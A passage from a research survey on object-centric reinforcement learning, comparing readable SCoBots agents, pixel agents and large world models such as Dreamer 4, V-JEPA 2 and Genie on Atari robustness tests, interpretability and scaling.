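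Guidance helped most on Kangaroo and Skiing, but in those games the researchers also added rewards that the pixel agent didn't get. In Skiing, they first rewarded the agent for being close to the flags, but it learned to stop between them, so they added a second reward, for speed, to keep it moving.

The pixel baseline is also weak. On an older version of the games, which doesn't repeat actions at random, the same researchers' pixel agent scored 13,297 on Kangaroo and 10,433 on Asterix, far above any score in the table. That agent also trained with clipped rewards, a standard aid that limits the size of each reward, whereas the agents in the table trained without clipping. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 13,525 on Kangaroo for pixel-based PPO trained for 200 million frames with random action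 repeats. SCoBots thus did well against a pixel agent with the same small training budget, but the comparison is weak evidence of the best score each design can reach.

Guided SCoBots trained in 7.6 hours on average, the pixel agent in 10.8 and unguided SCoBots in 12.5. Without guidance, training was slow on games with many objects, and Seaquest took 25 hours. The SCoBots were faster than they would otherwise be because they used OCAtari, a tool that reads the objects from the game's memory almost perfectly. Detecting objects from images would take longer.

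### Missed objects and missing relations

To imitate the errors of a real detector, Delfosse and colleagues hid each object with 5% probability and added random noise with a standard deviation of 3 pixels to its coordinates. Agents trained with these errors learned about as well as agents trained without them on every game except Kangaroo. The test used only the neural version of SCoBots. A decision tree might perform worse, because a shift of a few pixels can move a value across one of the tree's thresholds and change the action.

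Real detectors can also make errors that random noise doesn't imitate, such as repeatedly missing the same small object. Delfosse and colleagues report that replacing OCAtari with an unsupervised detector after training lowered performance, and that training with the detector in place helped. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024) also trains SCoBots with the detector in place, using one that learns without labels.

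Removing the named relations hurt the readable tree policy more than the neural one. The tree did noticeably worse on six of nine games, and the neural policy on one. A network can learn to subtract one coordinate from another, but each test in the tree compares a single number with a fixed threshold. The tree can decide whether to move up with one test if it is given the vertical distance between ball and paddle, but if it has only their two heights, it has to check many combinations. The paddle in Pong is 16 pixels tall and moves over a range of 156, so even a rough rule would need about ten bands, each with its own tests.

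### The opponent's paddle in Pong

Delfosse and colleagues examined an unguided tree for Pong and found that it positioned its paddle based on the height of the opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball. This shortcut works because the opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down with a small delay. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle was 99.6%.

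The researchers then hid the opponent, which kept playing. Both the SCoBots and the pixel-based agents fell to the level of random play. Importance maps, which mark the parts of an image that influence a network's decision, had not revealed this weakness in the pixel-based agents. They highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect from an agent that plays properly.

To correct this, the researchers removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained a new agent, which could play with the opponent visible or hidden. Agents that got an extra reward for staying level with the ball also stopped depending on the opponent.

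In ordinary Pong, the guided agent scores 17.5 and the unguided one 17.2, so the scores don't show that one agent follows the ball and the other follows the opponent. Reading the tree exposed the reliance on the opponent, though a person still had to recognize it as a fault. This is the best evidence in these experiments that a readable policy has practical value.

In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to a captive joey, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. The pixel agents and unguided SCoBots collected points without finishing the level. The guided SCoBots, which received an added reward for approaching the joey, finished it every time.

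### Masked frames and modified games

*HackAtari* (2024) turned tests like the hidden opponent into a benchmark, with 50 variations on 16 Atari games. Blüml and colleagues used such variations to test OCCAM, their method of blacking out everything except the objects. OCCAM's policy is an ordinary convolutional network, so masking simplifies its input but doesn't make its decisions readable. The table compares average scores for agents that trained only on the original games and received ordinary pixels, binary masks (white boxes on black) or a list of object properties.

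| Game | Pixels | Binary masks | Object properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 96.3 | 98.6 | 100.0 |
| Boxing, new colours | −2.4 | 96.2 | 100.0 |
| River Raid | 7,849 | 8,077 | 3,934 |
| River Raid, new colours | 393 | 8,179 | 3,583 |
| River Raid, straight river | 6,689 | 2,705 | 3,063 |
| Freeway | 31.8 | 33.0 | 30.4 |
| Freeway, stopped cars | 7.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Pong | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
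| Pong, opponent stops after its shot | −4.4 | 11.3 | −21.0 |
| Pong, hidden opponent | – | 21.0 | −20.9 |

Recolouring objects ruins the pixel agent's performance on Boxing and River Raid but hardly affects the other two agents. This is partly by construction, because those agents receive each object as a white box whatever its colour. It also depends on OCAtari, which finds objects by reading the game's memory, so new colours don't hinder it. A detector that works from images could miss recoloured objects.

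Object-based agents can still fail when a game's rules change. In Freeway, agents given masks or object properties never cross the road when all the cars are stopped, even though crossing is then trivial. In River Raid, masks remove the riverbanks, and the agent seems to have memorized the river's course instead. When the river is made straight, the masked agent loses two thirds of its score, while the pixel agent loses only 15%.

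Blüml, Tatai and colleagues later ran a larger test with 17 games and about 30 variations. Most variations should make a game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged. The table gives some results for two pixel-based agents, PPO and IMPALA, which has a larger network.

| Variation | PPO, original | PPO, changed | IMPALA, original | IMPALA, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stops after its shot | 18 | −15 | 9 | 6 |
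| Boxing, red player | 99 | −1 | 94 | −3 |
| Breakout, red paddle and ball | 391 | 4 | 303 | 76 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 | 0 | 6,244 | 0 |
| Freeway, stopped cars | 31 | 8 | 33 | 35 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved 3 pixels | 1,406 | 1,158 | 11,514 | 8,252 |

Both agents score zero in Kangaroo once the dangers are gone, even though nothing stops them from climbing to the joey. This fits the earlier finding that agents learn to punch monkeys instead of climbing.

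About 130 people also took part. Each practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and a variation. On average, they did better on the variation in 13 games and worse in two, Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man, so most of the variations were not harder for people.

SCoBots had the smallest overall drop in score of any agent in the study, about 20%, and lost less than 30% on nine of the 15 games. Other object-based agents also handled new colours well, but most changes to gameplay caused large drops. An agent can, however, lose much of its score and still play at a high level. IMPALA lost more than half its score on ten of the 15 games, but its average across all the variations stayed above the level of expert human players.

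### Whether readability must lower the score

Making a policy readable may lower its score, because a readable policy has to use concepts people can name and rules they can follow, and these restrictions can't raise the best attainable score.

Rudin rejects the idea that this must cause a loss in practice. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* argues that developers should design interpretable models from the start, because explaining black boxes can perpetuate bad practice. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) argues that for high-stakes decisions, developers should aim for an interpretable model as accurate as the black box, and that most people never try to build an interpretable model. If so, a shortage of good interpretable models is weak evidence that they can't exist.

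Several of the Atari results support the idea of a trade-off between readability and score. Lists of object properties were the most readable input that Blüml and colleagues tested, and they scored lower than pixels on seven of ten games, tied on Pong and scored higher on two. On Breakout they scored 49, compared with 290 for pixels. The decision trees needed hand-chosen relations to remain competitive on six games. With enough training, pixel-based PPO scored more than three times as high as guided SCoBots on Kangaroo, although it did so by pursuing points rather than the joey.

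Other results support Rudin's position. SCoBots lost no score on Pong and almost none on Freeway, and with limited training they beat the pixel agent on most games. The correction in Pong made the agent more reliable without lowering its score. The misleading importance maps also support Rudin's objection to explaining black boxes after the fact, since they suggested that the agent was playing soundly when it was relying on a shortcut.

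Much of the disagreement depends on whether the chosen objects and relations cover what a game requires. Two paddles and a ball are enough for Pong, but the current concepts don't cover mazes, and Delfosse and colleagues say SCoBots would need new ones to play Ms. Pac-Man. Someone could add a concept for paths through a maze, so a low score with today's concepts doesn't refute Rudin, but raising the score this way would take more human work. A person already has to decide, game by game, which properties, relations and actions a guided SCoBot keeps, and the result on Boxing suggests that the person can choose badly.

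These experiments can't settle whether readability is worth a loss of performance in general. An undetected shortcut does much more harm in a high-stakes decision than in a video game, so a small loss of accuracy might be worth accepting there. In the Atari results, the loss varies by game and can be zero.

### How far anyone has measured readability

SCoBots have the strongest evidence of readability among the agents discussed so far, but that evidence is a case study. The agent's own developers found the fault in Pong. They didn't test whether other people could find it, how long that would take, or whether readers of the tree could predict the agent's next action. The complete trees may also be hard to understand, since Delfosse and colleagues list shallower ones as future work. Their examples show the path of tests for a single state, which is much easier to follow than the complete policy.

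The slot-based world models offer less readability. Mosbach and colleagues describe SOLD's attention patterns as interpretable because they focus on the parts of the scene that matter for the task. The pixel agents' importance maps in Pong also focused on the right objects, but people would have drawn the wrong conclusion from them. SOLD's attention maps could mislead in the same way if, for example, the policy used a distractor's position as a cue for the target's.

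Nishimoto and Matsubara introduced relevance scores in STICA, and COMET uses them too. These scores directly affect the policy, but Vakhitov and colleagues warn that COMET's are learned weights, not identified causal effects. The slots also exchange information before COMET applies the scores, so a high score for the target's slot doesn't show that the policy used only the target.

Vakhitov and colleagues conclude that causal attention improves interpretability. Their evidence is pictures of the scores, along with success rates and returns, which measure task performance, not interpretability. Attention maps and relevance scores don't show whether people understand or predict SOLD, STICA and COMET any better than DreamerV3, so the benefit in readability is unmeasured.

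Researchers could measure readability in Pong by training some agents that rely on a known shortcut and some that don't, then asking people to tell them apart using decision trees, slot attention maps or DreamerV3's decoded predictions. They could compare the share of correct answers with the difference in score.

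## Adoption of object structure in large world models

Dreamer 4, V-JEPA 2 and Cosmos 3 learn from thousands to millions of hours of video, and none divides its latent into objects. Google DeepMind has announced two other prominent world models, Genie 3 and Genie 4, without describing their latents. A performance cost is one possible explanation among several for why large models seldom use object slots.

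### What the large models use

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduces Dreamer 4, which replaces the list of categorical codes in its predecessor, DreamerV3, with a set of continuous vectors. A tokenizer cuts each frame into patches and adds learned latent tokens, which gather information from the patches through ordinary attention. It learns by reconstructing the frame from those tokens, usually with some of the patches hidden. The dynamics model uses 256 tokens per Minecraft frame, or 512 per frame of real-world video. Unlike slots, these tokens don't compete for patches, and nothing makes a token represent a single object, such as a tree or tool.

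*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) is a video model from Meta that learns to predict the features of hidden parts of a video. For robot planning, it encodes each frame as a 16 by 16 grid of patch features with 1,408 numbers each, or 360,448 numbers per frame, about 470 times as many as Causal-JEPA's predictor receives on Push-T. The next version, *V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026), keeps the patches but makes their features more precise in space, partly by applying the training loss to visible patches as well as hidden ones.

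NVIDIA's *Cosmos 3* (2026) describes a model with two image encoders, one for understanding scenes and one for generating them. Both produce grids. In the generation encoder's grid, each token covers 32 by 32 pixels over four frames, so a 640 by 640 video has 400 tokens for every four frames, regardless of what the scene contains.

The Genie models generate worlds that a user can explore in real time. Neither *Genie 3*, the announcement by Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025), nor *Genie 4*, Google DeepMind's page for the October 2026 successor, gives the latent format or the amount of training data. It is therefore unknown whether any part of either model is organized by object. The news article *Game Worlds on Tap* describes the earlier Genie 2 as a latent diffusion model with an encoder, a transformer and a decoder, but adds that its developers didn't reveal how they built it.

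| Model | Training data | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Dreamer 4 | 2,541 hours of Minecraft play | finding diamonds without practising in the game |
| V-JEPA 2 | over 1 million hours of video, then 62 hours of robot video | recognizing and anticipating actions, moving objects with a robot arm |
| Cosmos 3 | text, images, video, audio and actions | answering questions, generating video, controlling robots |
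| Genie 3 | not stated | explorable worlds, including some for training agents |
| Genie 4 | not stated | explorable worlds with sound, early robot simulations |

Dreamer 4 predicts interactions between objects well without slots. Human players tried 16 tasks inside the world model, such as building a wall and riding a boat, and completed 14. They completed five in a large version of Oasis, the best earlier Minecraft model that Hafner and colleagues tested. The agent trained inside Dreamer 4's world model made an iron pickaxe in 29% of 1,000 one-hour episodes and obtained diamonds in 0.7%.

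Large world models still make some errors that object structure is meant to prevent. Items in Dreamer 4's inventory sometimes change over time, and Google DeepMind lists drifting object permanence among Genie 4's limitations. Slots might reduce such errors, although they can also lose or swap objects.

### The reasons developers give

Hafner and colleagues use many tokens per frame because more tokens improve the image. Going from 64 to 256 lowered the Fréchet video distance from 91 to 57, where lower is better. It also made each training step more than three times as long and cut generation from 28.9 to 21.4 frames per second, just above the 20 at which Minecraft runs. They accepted nearly all the slowdown that real-time play allows in order to use a larger latent, whereas slot models try to keep the latent small. The gain in image quality supports using many vectors, but it doesn't show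 that grouping them by object would be a mistake.

Assran and colleagues say they predict features instead of pixels because a model that predicts pixels must model unpredictable details, such as the position of every blade of grass, while a feature predictor can focus on things like the path of a moving object. This reasoning applies equally to slots, since Causal-JEPA also predicts features.

Parker-Holder and Fruchter come closest to stating an objection to built-in structure. They argue that Genie 3's worlds are more dynamic and rich than those of methods that need an explicit 3D representation of the scene, because the model creates them frame by frame. Their argument is about 3D geometry, not object slots. In an interview for a16z speedrun's *Inside Google DeepMind's Quest to Build Infinite Digital Worlds*, Parker-Holder also recalled that latent diffusion had been shown to scale well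 by the time work on Genie 2 began, and called Genie 2 a bet that generating video step by step could scale too.

NVIDIA argues that generation relies on a "compact, structured representation of the world", but the representation in Cosmos 3 is a grid. None of these statements explains why the models lack slots. The developers may have tried slots and seen worse results, rejected them without testing them, or never considered them.

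### Reward, messy scenes and engineering

The smaller experiments don't show that slots reliably lower reward, which alone could have explained their absence from large world models. DreamerV3 beat SOLD by 14 points at pushing a red block, but ObjectZero roughly matched EfficientZero V2, and slots led by a wide margin on some odd-one-out tasks. Reward also doesn't directly shape the large models' latents, because Dreamer 4's tokenizer finishes training before the agent learns about rewards, and V-JEPA 2 plans without rewards. Developers could still have chosen these designs based on how well the finished agents performed.

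Unreliable object discovery better explains why models of general video lack object structure. Kim judges the record of object-centric models strongest for manipulation and for search over scenes made of distinct things, and weaker as a general method. Genie 4's examples include flowing water, a river of billowing satin and a crowded railway platform. One prompt is for a room with thousands of porcelain animals. If every slot sent a message to every other, as in ObjectZero, 1,000 animals would require 999,000 messages per prediction, while a grid would be the same size as for an empty room. This explanation is less convincing for V-JEPA 2's robot tasks, in which an arm moves a few objects on a table.

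Slots also take extra engineering, because developers must choose how many to use, check that they separate the objects and, in designs like OC-STORM, annotate frames by hand. Grid encoders can come from existing models. For example, NVIDIA took Cosmos 3's video encoder from Wan2.2, an existing video generator, and kept it frozen. This difference could shrink if more slot encoders worked across environments, as Slot-JEPA's does.

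Low demand for readable latents is the hardest explanation to test. Google DeepMind proposes uses for Genie 4 that range from filmmaking to training agents but don't include inspecting its latent. This omission doesn't show that nobody wants to inspect it. People can also learn about these models by watching or playing what they generate. Oasis players found that the model often filled in large structures after they had placed only a few blocks, a fault that a standard image metric might not have detected. Slots would have to reveal more than such tests do, and their benefit to people inspecting a model is still unmeasured.

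### The argument from scale

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton argued that general methods that take advantage of growing computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. He listed objects among the simple ideas that researchers should stop building into their systems. On this view, slots may help a small agent with little data, but a large model will learn whatever object structure it needs, even in scenes where people would struggle to say what the objects are.

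V-JEPA 2 offers some evidence that scale helps unstructured models. Assran and colleagues measured average accuracy on six recognition tests while scaling up the encoder's training:

| Change | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| 2 million to 22 million videos | 1.0 points |
| 300 million to 1 billion parameters | 1.5 points |
| 90,000 to 252,000 training steps | 0.8 points |
| Higher resolution and longer clips | 0.7 points |

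Together these changes raised accuracy from 84.2% to 88.2%. Every change helped, but using eleven times as many videos added only one percentage point. These accuracy figures come from recognition tests, which don't measure control.

Improvements to large models don't come only from scale. V-JEPA 2.1 raised a real robot's grasping success rate by 20 points over V-JEPA 2's planner. Mur-Labadia and colleagues combined more data and a larger model with changes to the training loss, so the gain can't be credited to any one of these changes. But Kim points out that physical action often depends on local geometry and object boundaries, which spatially precise features preserve better. How a latent arranges information may therefore matter in a large model, even if slots aren't the right arrangement.

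Slots also build in less knowledge than one might expect from Sutton's argument. Slot Attention mainly assumes that a limited number of competing vectors can describe a scene, and it contains no definition of a block or a robot arm. Dividing an image into patches involves assumptions too. The disagreement is about whether the slot assumption keeps helping as models and data grow.

In Kapl and colleagues' question-answering tests, using a larger network to read the representations shrank or reversed the lead that slots had over patches, as Sutton would predict. Even the larger network is tiny compared with Dreamer 4, so the trend may not continue at that scale.

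### The case for adding objects to large models

Researchers can combine slots with large-scale pretraining. Slot-JEPA, which builds its slots from the pretrained features of V-JEPA 2.1, clearly beat a patch-based version with the same kind of predictor. Object structure seems to help even when the patch features are already strong, although part of the gain came from Slot-JEPA's different measure of distance to the goal.

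Object inputs may also help when a robot has to handle more objects than it trained with, as FIOC-WM's lead over DreamerV3 in that test suggests. The Slot-JEPA and FIOC-WM results both come from simulators, and DreamerV3 is far smaller than the models in this section.

Large robot policies can do well without slots. A version of Cosmos 3 trained further on robot data scored 39.7 on NVIDIA's main test of robot policies, while π0.5, an earlier policy, scored 28.1. The comparison included no object-centric version of either policy, so it doesn't show whether object inputs would have raised the scores.

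None of these experiments compares slot and unstructured models trained from scratch on equal data and compute at the scale of V-JEPA 2 or Dreamer 4. Slot-JEPA was trained on about 240,000 clips, roughly a ninetieth of V-JEPA 2's 22 million videos. Evidence that unstructured models improve with scale therefore doesn't show that slot models would improve less. A fair test would need to train each design at several model sizes to show whether the gap widens or closes.

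Dreamer 4 would be a convenient place to start, because its tokenizer already uses learned tokens that attend to patches. Researchers could make those tokens compete for patches, as slots do, and leave the data, model size and dynamics model unchanged. They would also have to vary the number of tokens, since 256 competing tokens might split each object into many pieces. The experiment would be expensive, since Hafner and colleagues trained their models on 256 to 1,024 Google TPU chips.

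### Recovering object information afterwards

Another option is to train an unstructured model normally and extract object information from it later. The usual tool is a probe, a small network that learns to predict a known property from the frozen latent. A linear probe for an object's position $y_i$ in image $i$ would minimize

$$\min_{W,b}\sum_i\lVert Wz_i+b-y_i\rVert^2$$

where $z_i$ is the latent, and $W$ and $b$ are the only quantities that change. If the probe predicts positions accurately in new images, the latent must contain them in a simple form.

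V-JEPA 2.1 is a recent example. It has no built-in depth map, but Mur-Labadia and colleagues recovered a useful one from its features with a linear probe, a very simple readout. In photographs of indoor rooms, the probe estimated depth, the distance from the camera to each visible surface, with a root mean square error of 0.307 metres.

Reading a model with probes does not lower its performance, because the probes leave the model and its policy unchanged. Interpretability would instead require labelled examples and work to train the probes, with a risk of misreading their results. If probes could recover objects as reliably as slots represent them, readability would no longer be a good reason to accept a lower return. Slots would then be worth using only if they improved control, as they did on the odd-one-out tasks.

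The depth result doesn't show how well probes would recover objects, because a depth map gives the distance to each surface but not which patches belong to the same object. In a test more closely related to objects, a model must predict which object a person wearing a camera will use next, and how. V-JEPA 2.1 set a new best result on this test, with a mean average precision of 7.71 out of 100. The low score may reflect the difficulty of predicting people's behaviour more than a lack of object information, so it doesn't settle the question either.

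A complex probe can also make a latent look more readable than it is, because the probe may compute the answer itself. Assran and colleagues used a four-layer attention network as a probe to recognize actions from V-JEPA 2's frozen features, with 77.3% accuracy. This is good evidence that the features are useful, but a linear probe with the same accuracy would be stronger evidence that the information is easy to read.

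Researchers using probes must decide in advance what to look for. Sparse autoencoders avoid this by expressing each vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary, and researchers then work out what each feature represents. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Egocentric State-Change Features in Frozen V-JEPA Representations* (2026) applies this method to a V-JEPA model and reports features that correspond to changes in the state of things in first-person video.

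Finding information in a latent doesn't show that the policy uses it. In Yoon and colleagues' experiments, a separate network could recover object positions from Slot Attention's slots, but the agent that received those slots almost never completed the pushing task. To test for use, researchers have to change the information and see whether the agent's action changes. Slots could keep an advantage here because a researcher can replace the vector for one block. In an unstructured latent, changing the block's position along the direction a probe found may also alter other things. Kim also argues that a single undivided vector is hard to intervene on. Comparing the two kinds of edit in agents with equal returns would show how much readability slots add beyond what probes can recover.
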